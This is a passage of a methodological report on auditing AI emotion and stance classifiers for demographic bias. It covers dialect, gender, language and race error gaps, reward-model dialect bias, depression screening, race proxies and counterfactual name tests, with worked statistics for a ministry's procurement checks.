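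The choice of comments matters as much as the choice of raters. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), the GoEmotions comments date from 2005 to 2019 and have a median length of 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). The developers filtered them to reduce profanity and replaced names and religions with placeholders. A consultation response, by contrast, may be two pages long, contain profanity, and name the official responsible. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports that the number of examples varies widely between emotions. It also cites earlier work showing that more labels fit a GoEmotions comment when its context is missing.

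Some of the labels are probably wrong by any standard. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) selected training examples whose labels looked suspicious and had a language model revise them, which changed the labels on 31 GoEmotions comments. Because the examples were selected for looking suspicious, that count can't be used to estimate how common errors are in the whole collection. Classifiers trained on the revised labels did slightly better on GoEmotions, but the same procedure made results worse on another dataset. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) also reports better results on GoEmotions after correcting for label noise, but it scored its models against the majority label, so the improvement was in agreement with the majority.

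None of this shows that the Indian raters read AAE, or any other dialect, less accurately than American raters would have. The best evidence that outsiders' labels can disadvantage a dialect is older and concerns offensiveness. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators, and the classifiers trained on their labels, were more likely to call AAE tweets offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in AAE. Since the tweets stayed the same, this is causal evidence that the information changed annotators' judgments. But the study tested an earlier generation of classifiers and did not measure how current models label anger or opposition.

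A prompted language model may never have been trained specifically on GoEmotions. But if the vendor tests its accuracy against labels like these, the results can still mislead the buyer.

### Preference training and standard English

To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers typically show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences as a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the people who made the choices rarely saw AAE, or disliked it, the reward model may give it low scores. The language model could then learn to avoid the dialect and associate it with bad answers, which might affect how it labels comments written in AAE.

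*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items, each consisting of a prompt with a better and a worse answer. A fixed set of rules converted the items into African American English (AAE). After the conversion, the models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored standard English answers higher than the AAE versions of the same answers.

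Since only the dialect was meant to change, this comes close to causal evidence about reward models. But the conversion produced phrases like "deh owner of deh device", so a low score may reflect the odd text more than the AAE. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models gave higher scores to standard English, nine gave higher scores to AAE, and two showed no significant difference. That comparison is also limited, because most of the texts were tweets without a prompt, whereas a reward model normally scores an answer to a question.

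Mire and colleagues also found very little AAE in the public preference datasets used to train these models. They suggest that this explains part of the lost accuracy, which is reasonable, but the evidence is correlational. They did not test whether a language model trained with a biased reward model mislabels what people write. That would require testing the finished model, for example by giving it the same message in two dialects.

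### Gaps between languages and cultures

The same concerns apply to people who write in other languages, for which researchers have tested somewhat newer models. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 1,166 short written scenarios in each of seven languages, and a smaller set with pictures. Each scenario asks how someone would feel, and at least five native speakers chose an answer from 14 emotions. For example, when relatives greet you with kisses on the cheek, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers chose happiness, while Chinese and Japanese speakers chose embarrassment.

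The team scored the answers in two ways. The first is accuracy, the share of answers that matched the native speakers' most common label. The second also accepts their second most common label and uses macro-F1, which averages F1 across the emotions, weighting rare and common ones equally.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Swahili | Two-label F1, English | Two-label F1, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
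| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 50.4% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 38.3% | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57.2% | 24.1% | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.7% | 18.2% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o's gap is about 3 points on one measure and 15 on the other, so a vendor could honestly describe it as small or large. Poor reference labels are unlikely to explain the gaps, because annotators agreed at least as well in Swahili as in English. But the gaps are probably larger than they would be on ordinary text, because Dai and colleagues translated every scenario from English and kept only those that models had labeled differently in different languages.

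Dai and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned non-Western emotional norms. A shortage of text may well contribute, but accuracy doesn't rise consistently with the amount of text available in each language. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was less accurate in Spanish (33.6%) than in Swahili, although there is far more Spanish online. GPT-4o was least accurate in Chinese, and Swahili was its second-best language.

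Part of the explanation may be how often the models use each emotion label. All 17 labeled the written scenarios as embarrassment less often than native speakers did. This lowers their accuracy most in Japanese, where embarrassment was the reference label for 326 scenarios, compared with 143 in Swahili.

Dai and colleagues also point to the Aya models, which their developers trained specifically for many languages and whose scores varied less between them. This evidence is weaker than it seems. The two Aya models that handle images do not officially support Swahili, so their results leave out the language on which several other models scored lowest. Aya-101 does support Swahili, but its scores varied little partly because they were low in every language, including 33% in English. The newest models in the benchmark came out in 2025, so its scores give reason to test a current model but can't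 replace that test.

### Whether some groups express emotion less openly

Some groups may put less of what they feel into writing. A model would then make more mistakes on their texts even if its training data were perfectly balanced. So far, we have instead assumed that the emotion is in the text and the model misses it.

Work on gender gives some support for this. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) found that classifiers miss men's self-reported emotions more often than women's. The researchers also checked how human readers had done on 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events with the emotion word removed. The readers chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. Their errors can't come from a web corpus, so the men's descriptions may have contained fewer clues. Another possibility is that readers and classifiers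 both recognize emotions best when they are described in a certain way, and women's descriptions fit it better.

In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) tested six models on 5,250 accounts of emotional events that students in 15 countries had written for a survey in the 1990s. Each country contributed 50 accounts for each of seven emotions. All the accounts were in English, many of them translated. The models had to name the emotion while playing a person from each of the 15 countries in turn.

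GPT-4o averaged 73% on the American accounts, but 80% on accounts from Malawi and Austria, 79% on those from Honduras and 78% on those from India. The Chinese accounts were lowest, at 62%. The American result doesn't fit the idea that models do best on the groups that dominate their training data. The nationality GPT-4o role-played made much less difference, with averages between 72% and 75%. With language and the mix of emotions held constant, the content of the accounts seems to have mattered more than the viewpoint the model adopted.

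Both explanations are probably partly right, in proportions that differ from group to group. Some countries' accounts may have been translated better than others, and the survey has been public for so long that models may have trained on parts of it. When GPT-4o was told to answer as a Chinese person, its accuracy on the Chinese accounts rose to 67%. The instruction added nothing to the accounts themselves, so at least some of the original errors came from misreading information that was already there.

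The ministry can check which one applies to its own comments. Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups tick "oppose" on the form and also write a comment. From the comments alone, the model identifies 90 opponents in group A and 70 in group B, so relying on its labels would miss 10 opponents in group A and 30 in group B, whatever the cause. If readers from group B's community identify 88 of its opponents, the information was in the text and the model missed it, so a different model might help. If they identify only 72, many of group B's writers left their opposition unstated, and a model with balanced training data would probably miss it too. The ministry then needs to ask everyone the question directly, including people who write by letter.

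### What a buyer can check when the corpus is secret

Vendors rarely disclose their training data. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data used to train GPT-4o or Llama 3, and a company selling a labelling tool may have licensed its model from another firm and know little more than the ministry does. The ministry can still ask for the exact name and version of the underlying model, whether anyone has fine-tuned it for emotion or stance, and on which dataset. If the dataset is GoEmotions, the ministry can read about how it was collected. It should also ask how each label is defined, because *Fear Is Not Always Fear* found that labels with the same name can mean different things in different datasets.

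The buyer should next ask where the annotators lived, which dialects they knew, how much context they saw, and whether the vendor kept their individual labels. The buyer should ask separately about the people who supplied the preference judgments. Many vendors will have no answer. Turdubaeva and Lee cite a survey that found that most work on emotion analysis leaves out the background of writers and annotators, and Mire and colleagues found little public information about who labels preference data. A vendor that can't answer has no basis for saying that it checked, though the lack of an answer isn't evidence of bias.

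Language coverage is easier to check, because developers often list the languages each version supports. Llama 3.2 11B, which Dai and colleagues included in their benchmark, did not officially support Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Swahili. Official support is only a minimum requirement, as the two Qwen models' Swahili scores show. The buyer should also find out whether the tool translates comments before labelling them, and which language it uses to instruct the model. Gemma 3 27B scored 30% on the benchmark's Japanese scenarios with pictures when the instructions were in Japanese, and 44% when they were in English.

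Whatever the vendor's answers, the most informative check is to test the product on a local sample. The ministry can take a few hundred comments from its past consultations, with enough from each language and dialect group to compare the groups. The sample should include the kinds of writing that GoEmotions mostly lacks, such as long letters, swearing, and complaints that name people. Readers label the comments under the ministry's written rules. Staff then run the product on the same comments, with the prompt and settings they intend to use, without showing the vendor the labels in advance.

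Such a test will show whether the product makes more errors on one group's comments, which is what the ministry needs to know before it buys. The test can't determine whether a given error came from a missing dialect, a filter, an annotator or a reward model. Because the vendor may replace the underlying model later, the contract should require notice of any new version, and the ministry should keep the sample private so that it can rerun the test.

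## Measuring error rates group by group

Suppose the ministry has run a product on a sample of past comments, and readers have labelled the same comments for anger. Groups A and B each wrote 100 of them, and 20 of each group's comments are angry.

| | Angry comments found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Reported as angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 12 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 90% | 0.71 | 14% |
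| **Group B** | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 90% | 0.78 | 26% |
| **Both** | 30 of 40 | 10 of 160 | 90% | 0.75 | 20% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for each group, and the overall figure of 20% is exactly right, yet the ministry's report would show group B as almost twice as angry as group A. Accuracy counts missed angry comments and false alarms equally, so it can't show that the model errs in opposite directions for the two groups. F1 is even more misleading, because it is higher for B, whose anger the model overstates by 30%. The problem shows in the separate rates, with a TPR of 60% for A and 90% for B, and an FPR of 2.5% for A and 10% for B.

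### Drawing the sample and computing the rates

Staff should draw a random sample within each group, from the same kind of mail the model will process. A single random sample of 1,000 comments across all groups would contain only about 30 from a group that writes 3% of them. Readers then label the comments under the ministry's written rules without seeing the model's output, with the same number of readers for every group.

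Next, staff run the model on the same comments and compute its FPR and TPR for each emotion in each group. If the model refuses to label a comment, staff count the refusal separately, because dropping it would hide a problem that may affect one group more than others.

Each rate needs a confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. In this report's first example, the model raised false alarms on 2 of group A's 40 calm comments and 6 of group B's 40. The 95% intervals run from about 1% to 17% for A and from 7% to 29% for B, so the threefold gap could easily be due to chance. Staff should also report an interval for the difference itself, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

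### How many texts each group needs

The number of texts needed in each group to tell two rates apart, p₁ and p₂, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of declaring a gap where none exists. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. For false positive rates of 10% and 15%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680.

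Only comments without the emotion count towards the false positive rate (FPR), and only comments with it count towards the true positive rate (TPR), so the number of comments that people must label depends on how common the emotion is.

| Rates to tell apart | Usable texts per group | Comments to label if 20% are angry | Comments to label if 5% are angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 10% and 15% | 680 without anger | 850 | 720 |
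| FPR of 25% and 60% | 28 without anger | 35 | 30 |
| TPR of 80% and 70% | 290 with anger | 1,450 | 5,800 |

Large gaps between groups show up in a small labelled sample, but when an emotion such as anger is rare, staff must label many comments to measure how often the model misses it. They can reduce this work by labelling a larger share of the comments that the model flagged than of the rest. They must then weight the results back to the original proportions, or the model will seem better at finding anger than it is.

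Even 680 calm texts in each group give only a rough measurement. If the observed error rates were 10% and 15%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. With 200 calm texts in each group, a test would detect a gap of that size only about a third of the time, so a vendor's report of "no significant difference" from such a small sample is weak evidence that the error rates are equal.

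The formula also assumes the texts are independent. Six hundred copies of a campaign letter provide roughly as much information as one letter, and several comments from the same person provide less than the same number from different people. Testing many emotions raises the chance of a false finding. Seven emotions with two rates each require 14 tests, and 14 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false finding about half the time. Staff should decide beforehand which comparisons matter most, and use a stricter threshold for the rest.

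### False anger and missed joy in African American English

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured these rates for AAE in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. They began with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 and scored each for dialect density, a measure of how many AAE features it contained. These included the habitual "be", the absent "is" in "she a nurse", local slang, and two kinds of profanity. They then sampled 875 tweets, about half of them AAE-dense, and had people label each for seven emotions. Three African American readers who speak AAE supplied all the reference labels for the AAE-dense tweets. Those three and nine other readers supplied the rest.

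SpanEmo, a fine-tuned classifier popular with researchers, falsely labelled as angry 60% of tweets dense in African American English (AAE) and 25% of the less dense ones. GPT-4o-mini made this error far less often, about 12% of the time overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on AAE-dense tweets, the largest ratio among the four best models. An agency needs the gap in percentage points as well as the ratio. GPT-4o-mini's figures imply a gap of roughly 12 points and SpanEmo's gap was 35, so SpanEmo would distort a count of angry tweets much more despite its smaller ratio.

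GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in AAE-dense tweets as in less dense ones. It missed only about 9% of joyful tweets overall, so the ratio is probably based on a small number of tweets, but SpanEmo and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on more diverse texts also missed joy more often in the AAE-dense tweets. All three models wrongly labelled tweets as joyful more often in the less dense group.

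None of this shows in the averages across emotions. GPT-4o-mini's precision was 0.55 on all the tweets and 0.57 on the AAE-dense ones, and its recall was 0.70 and 0.69, respectively. A buyer who saw only those figures would conclude that dialect made no difference.

Swearing seems to explain part of the gap. Labels from the models and from readers outside the community tracked profanity, including a reclaimed slur, more closely than the AAE speakers' labels did. But profanity also counted towards dialect density, so the AAE-dense set was likely to contain more swearing. Some of the gap may come from how models treat swearing in anyone's writing, and the study can't isolate the effect of AAE grammar.

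Each set has hundreds of tweets, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 25% against 60%. The reference labels are a bigger concern. Three people can't represent all speakers of AAE. About a quarter of the AAE-dense tweets had only one reader and the rest had two, while the less dense tweets averaged 3.4 readers each. Dorn and colleagues describe two rules for combining labels, and under one of them, a single reader who sees strong anger is enough to label a tweet angry. That rule would label tweets with more readers angry more often, lowering the FPR on the less dense tweets and exaggerating the gap. But the AAE speakers generally saw more anger than the outsiders did, so using only their labels probably lowered the FPR on AAE-dense tweets. Scoring both sets against only the AAE speakers' labels would be a fairer comparison.

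The team counted an emotion as present if a fine-tuned classifier scored it at least 0.05, a threshold low enough to produce many false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, SpanEmo's rates would fall, and the gap between them might change. The threshold can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result, because that model names the emotions directly.

The tweets and models are also old. Slang has changed since 2014, and current models are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that all 19 tested models rated the same sentence as angrier when it was written in AAE, so the direction of the anger error extends to a wider set of models. The size of the gap in a current product still needs measuring.

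Dorn and colleagues also compared several models' predictions across neighbourhoods. The African American share of a neighbourhood's population correlated positively with predicted anger (median correlation 0.27) and negatively with predicted joy (−0.10). Nobody had labelled the full set of tweets, so these figures aren't error rates, and some neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about. But a city that used such a model to map public anger would get this pattern, and the labelled sample gives good reason to suspect that false alarms cause some of it.

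### Emotions that classifiers miss in men's writing

The main weakness of the dialect study was its reliance on readers' judgments. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* instead used the mood tags that writers gave their own posts on TalkLife, a platform for sharing feelings. The paper analysed 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female, using 16 tags such as "lonely", "furious" and "excited". It checked whether each classifier correctly identified a post as positive or negative, and counted two kinds of error: returning the opposite sentiment and returning "neutral".

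The researchers publicly registered two competing hypotheses before the analysis. Classifiers might do worse on women's posts because women are underrepresented in much training data, or worse on men's because men tend to express emotion less openly. The results supported the second hypothesis. Classifiers gave the opposite sentiment significantly more often for men in all 18 combinations of model and sentiment, in 43 of 45 combinations of model and emotion, and in 115 of 144 comparisons at the level of individual mood tags. The error rate was never significantly higher for women.

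The significance tests treated posts as independent, although users averaged nearly 12 each, so the results look somewhat more certain than they are. With so many users and such a consistent pattern, this probably doesn't change the conclusion. The comparison also can't separate gender from other differences between the men and women on TalkLife, such as their age or what they wrote about.

All nine language models in the study also made more errors on men's posts. The team had not included these models in the registered plan, however, and treats their results as exploratory. To protect users' privacy, the team ran only models small enough to operate locally, with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The size of the gap in the strongest commercial models is unknown.

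The team suspected that models might learn this error from human annotators, so they turned to enISEAR, the set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events. Human readers had also done worse on men's descriptions in that set. Five readers labelled each description. Taking the majority label reduced the error rate to 23.4% for men and 18.2% for women, but the gap stayed about as wide as for individual labels. More readers of the same kind would correct careless answers without making men's emotions as easy to recognise as women's. The result is consistent with the team's suspicion, but it can't show that the models learned the error from annotators.

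To show what such gaps could do to a comparison, the team calculated a bias attribution factor. It is the percentage by which a classifier would report more of an emotion among women than among men if the two groups actually expressed it equally often:

k̂ = (1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

Here e is the error rate for women and Δ is the additional error for men. Suppose women and men are equally lonely, but a classifier misses 40% of women's lonely posts and 45% of men's. It finds 60% and 55%, so it will report 9% more loneliness among women. A better classifier that missed 10% and 15% would have the same five-point gap but report only about 6% more.

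The factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, and reached 50%. On average it was highest for "excited" (24%), "furious" (17%) and "lonely" (16%), and lowest for "annoyed" (4%). It averaged only 5% for "angry", which means nearly the same as "furious", so the results seem to depend partly on how people use particular tags. The team compares these figures with real changes in emotion on social media, including a 20% rise in anxiety after a prime minister's election in Spain and a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after Kobe Bryant's death.

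That comparison can make the danger seem greater than it usually is. The factor applies in full when an institution compares men directly with women, but most groups include both. If the share of women among a survey's respondents rose from 50% to 60%, the classifier in the loneliness example would detect 58% of lonely posts instead of 57.5%, and reported loneliness would rise by less than 1%. The formula also leaves out false alarms. Every post in the analysis had an emotional tag, so the data can't be used to measure how often classifiers label men's or women's neutral writing as emotional.

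### Depression screening and race

Missing an emotion is most serious when it keeps someone from getting help. Researchers have tried for years to screen for depression using people's language. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) showed that such screening might work much less well for Black Americans. They compared the Facebook posts of 868 people with their answers to a standard depression questionnaire. Half the participants were Black and half were White, and the two groups were matched on age and gender.

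| | Correlation with depression scores, White participants | Correlation with depression scores, Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Model trained on White participants' posts** | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| **Model trained on Black participants' posts** | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black participants' own posts didn't help, though it would be the obvious remedy if missing data caused the problem. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more often, but Black participants' use of "I" did not vary with depression. Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they hadn't measured, such as tone of voice.

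Two critics thought the first explanation premature. De Freitas (2024) objected in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that Facebook posts are public, and that people who face prejudice may have particular reason to keep mental illness private. Wang (2024) noted in *Large language models for depression prediction* that the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants than on Black ones, which neither of the original explanations accounts for. Wang also complained that the original paper omitted the sizes of the training and test sets, and that the team had used an older language model without fine-tuning it. These objections leave the cause uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that a screening tool would work equally well for both groups.

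A later study found a different pattern with a newer model. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on transcripts of clinical interviews. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of people without depression whom the model correctly classifies as not depressed. With one worked example in the prompt, balanced accuracy was 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants.

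However, only nine African American and three Hispanic participants had depression. A fine-tuned classifier in the same study had a TPR of 0% for Hispanic participants, and a training method meant to help the worst-served group raised it to 88%. Both figures are based on three people, and a classifier that detects none of three could still have a true rate of up to about 70%. Junias and colleagues report highly significant differences between racial groups for GPT-4o-mini, but they calculated them from 20 repeated runs on the same interviews. Such a test can show that the model would give similar results if someone ran it again, but not that the differences would appear among new participants.

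Small samples are common in this field. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* reviewed ten studies of depression screening, and six used the same datasets of 275 people. Only two of the ten examined the errors their models made. Researchers may also miss the largest gaps, depending on which groups they compare. Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, classified speech transcripts in English, Spanish and Dutch, and found more consistent differences by age than by gender.

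An institution also cannot rely on error rates measured for a similar product. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, created 880 automated raters by combining 11 models with different prompts and scoring methods, then applied them to 189 interviews. Even among raters that met a reasonable standard of accuracy, two chosen at random disagreed on the screening decision for 40% of participants, on average. A group's error rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and scoring method that was tested, and changing any of them requires a new test.

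### When nobody recorded the writer's group

All of these comparisons require knowing which group each writer belongs to. Letters to a ministry seldom mention the writer's race, and many consultation forms have no question about it. Staff can infer the group from a proxy such as a name, an address or a dialect, but each proxy distorts the error rates differently.

Inferring writers' groups from their names mainly causes error by mixing the groups together. Suppose the true false positive rate is 5% for group A and 15% for group B, and 20% of the writers a tool assigns to each group belong to the other. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the measured rates will be 7% and 13%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so a real disparity can look smaller than it is. It can also fail to reach statistical significance, because the number of calm texts needed to detect it rises from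 about 140 per group to about 390.

Grouping people by address causes the same mixing, because few neighbourhoods contain only one group. Neighbours also share circumstances. If a ministry closes a local office, the comments from that area will differ in subject as well as authorship, and the model may make more errors there simply because it handles that subject badly.

Identifying Black writers by dialect is likely to err in the other direction, exaggerating the error rate for Black writers as a whole. Many of them use standard English when they write to officials, and a dialect detector would put them in the comparison group. The result can still be a good estimate of the error rate on texts in AAE. Detectors also misclassify some texts, as when one flagged lists of rappers' names as AAE.

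Language models can also guess race from names, and they can appear very accurate. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared several models and conventional tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. Among voters in the four categories that the tools could return, Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 89.3% of those it labelled, the highest figure of any tool. But it labelled only about half of them, and refused or answered "Unknown" for most of the rest. The conventional classifier pyethnicity labelled everyone and was correct for 78.5%. Haiku's apparent advantage over pyethnicity came from leaving out difficult names. When the researchers let pyethnicity skip as many voters as Haiku had, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

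Haiku labelled only a quarter of the Black voters as Black. It labelled 9.7% of the sample as Black, when the true share was 25%. An audit that used these labels would test far fewer Black writers than it should.

The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" also tended to be older, with an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters in the sample. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated that difference by 6.0 years, 4.4 of which came from which voters it labeled. This is informative refusal, meaning that whether a model answers is related to what a researcher wants to measure. In the ministry's case, younger writers may use more slang, and the classifier may mistake slang for anger. If so, a labeling tool that leaves out older Black writers would make the FPR for Black writers look higher than it is.

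In the study's sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of about 53 points. When the researchers treated each tool's most likely category as correct, every tool understated the gap, by 36% to 65%.

In a trial on 200 voters, telling Haiku that the labels were for academic research reduced refusals, raising the share it labelled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 61%. Using pyethnicity's labels for the voters Haiku didn't label almost eliminated the error in the age difference. The combination still understated the party gap by half, because it didn't correct wrong labels.

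A statistical method called BIRDiE came much closer, estimating the party gap at 54 points. It starts from each person's probability of belonging to each racial group, based on surname and area, and estimates group differences without assigning anyone to a single group. An American agency could in principle use it on calm comments to estimate each racial group's false-alarm rate. The agency would have to assume that, among people of the same race in the same area, false alarms are unrelated to surname. Pipal and colleagues tested the method on only two outcomes in one state, and they know of no validated equivalent for gender or for names outside the United States.

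For most institutions, asking people which group they belong to is simpler. The ministry can add an optional question to its form and store the answers apart from the comments, so that neither the readers nor the model sees them. Some people will skip the question, and they may write differently from those who answer. Staff can ask a random sample of those who skipped it or wrote by letter, explaining that the answers will be used only to check the software. If they still need a proxy for everyone else, they can compare it with the stated answers to learn how often the proxy is wrong, whom it leaves out, and whether the classifier's error rate differs between people the proxy places in the right group and those it doesn't.

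## Testing with texts that differ only in dialect or stated identity

When error rates differ between groups A and B, the ministry knows that its model serves one group worse, but not why. Group B may write longer comments, swear more, or complain about a different office. A counterfactual test holds these factors constant. Staff give the model two versions of a text that differ only in a cue to someone's identity, such as the name at the bottom, and compare the labels.

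Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad brought the method to emotion and sentiment software in 2018 with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences. It includes sentences that differ only in the person mentioned, such as "Alonzo feels angry" and "Adam feels angry". Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus to test 219 systems from a research competition, and several consistently gave slightly higher scores to sentences about one race or gender.

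Many of these sentences name the emotion, so the person's name can have little effect on the classification. Young and Matthews (2026) had a similar problem in a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They asked four models to rate patients' pain from case notes that included the patient's own rating, and two of the models copied that rating every time. Copying hides any bias, so they replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a limb. A test for anger likewise needs comments in which a reader has to infer the anger.

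### Building the pairs

Suppose the ministry wants to know whether a writer's name affects the anger label. Staff take 200 comments from past consultations and remove any details that reveal who wrote them. A typical one reads:

> This is the third time I have sent you this form. Somebody needs to explain to me why my money has stopped.

Testers sign one version of a text with a name common in group A and the other with a name common in group B, and keep every other word the same.

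Tests that use names to signal identity need several names for each group, because any single name may also suggest an age, a social class or a particular famous person. Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex in the cases they wrote themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, one model, Gemma 3 12B, rated the pain of the other seven groups 0.13 points higher on average than that of a White man called Greg Baker. The difference was 0.01 when the White man was called Todd Walsh. A test that used only Greg Baker could have mistaken the effect of one name for a small bias against White men.

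Dialect pairs are harder to write because both versions must convey the same feeling as well as the same facts. Automatic conversion can produce phrases that nobody would write, as it did in the tests of reward models, so native speakers should write or check both versions. Staff can also add a third version, in standard English with random typing errors, to test whether the model reacts to the dialect itself or to any unusual spelling.

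The number of different comments matters more than the number of runs. Young and Matthews began with six cases. A sign-flip test asks how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if each case were equally likely to favour either group. Six cases allow only 64 patterns of which group each case favours, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, however many times the models answer. Young and Matthews compared seven groups with White men, so a p-value of 0.031 could not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. They therefore based their main conclusions on another 50 cases, which a clinician had written for an earlier study.

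### Setting a flip rate against run-to-run noise

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the label changes. It means little alone, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can label the same comment differently on two runs. The share of labels that change when nothing else does is the noise floor. Suppose the ministry's test gives these results:

| | Labels that changed | Calm to angry | Angry to calm |
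|---|---|---|---|
| **Same comment and same group A name, run twice** | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 8 | 7 |
| **Same comment, group A name replaced by a group B name** | 18 of 200 (9%) | 14 | 4 |

The direction of the label changes matters as well as their overall rate of 9%, which the vendor could attribute almost entirely to noise. The reruns moved about as many comments towards anger as away from it, whereas the group B names produced 14 new angry labels and removed only 4. If names had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The net increase is ten angry labels in 200 comments, or five percentage points.

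This can happen when a few dozen comments are borderline. The model would have changed its label on many of them anyway, and the name influences which way the label changes. There can therefore be a real bias even when the flip rate is close to the noise floor. If the changes cancel out, a high flip rate can leave the totals about the same.

The ministry should also report the smallest effect that its test could reliably have found. Young and Matthews calculate this as:

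smallest detectable effect = 2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of pairs, and 2.80 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier to calculate sample sizes. The term s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, with each pair scored as +1 if the label moved towards anger, −1 if it moved away and 0 if it stayed the same. In this example s is about 0.30, so the smallest detectable effect is about six percentage points. A test of this size would miss a true five-point shift about a third of the time, and the ministry would need roughly 1,700 comments to detect a two-point shift reliably. Running each version several times and comparing the averages also makes smaller shifts detectable, because it reduces s.

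Some systems accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Giving both versions the same seed can remove some of the noise, but comparing the result with the noise floor is misleading if the reruns used different seeds. In Young and Matthews' first study, changing the stated race or sex altered one model's decision on strong opioids in 7.6% of same-seed pairs. The model, Ministral 3 14B, had a noise floor of 17.1%, so identity seemed to matter less than chance. When the researchers compared identities across different seeds, as they had for the floor, the rate was 18.8%. Using the same seed didn't help in half of the configurations that accepted one, including every configuration in which the model reasoned at length before answering.

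### Emotion and stated gender

Much of the research on gender and emotion in language models uses role-play. In *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked five models to answer as a man or a woman and name the emotion they would feel in situations such as an argument with a loved one. All five gave stereotyped answers, naming anger more often for men and sadness more often for women. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) had Llama 3.1 405B identify emotions while speaking as people of different backgrounds. The model was less accurate for underrepresented groups, and the errors compounded for personas in more than one such group.

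A model that plays a woman is given only her gender and a situation, so it has little but generalisations about women to draw on, whereas a model that labels a woman's letter can draw on what she wrote. Turdubaeva and Lee's results point the same way, since GPT-4o's accuracy depended much more on where the accounts came from than on the nationality it played. Persona results are therefore weak evidence about an agency that uses a model to label real responses to a proposal, though they are directly relevant to one that uses a model to simulate how the public would respond.

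Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, used a test closer to emotion labelling. They took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs, made one version of each with a man and one with a woman, and asked six models which of 26 emotions the person felt. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant gender difference for any emotion. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B each showed a significant difference for one emotion, and Llama 3.3 70B for two.

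The results don't support the paper's conclusion that most of the models are biased. Only four of the 155 comparisons showed a significant difference. Each comparison was tested at the 5% level without correction, so chance alone would be expected to produce about eight. None of the four involved anger or sadness, the emotions for which the persona study had found the clearest stereotypes.

Herbert and colleagues compared only the total number of times each emotion appeared for men and for women. Comparing each caption with its own counterpart would have made the test more sensitive by removing the variation between captions, and might have revealed smaller differences. The captions also describe people in the third person, so the test did not measure how a writer's gender affects a model's output.

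### Names in call scoring and pain assessment

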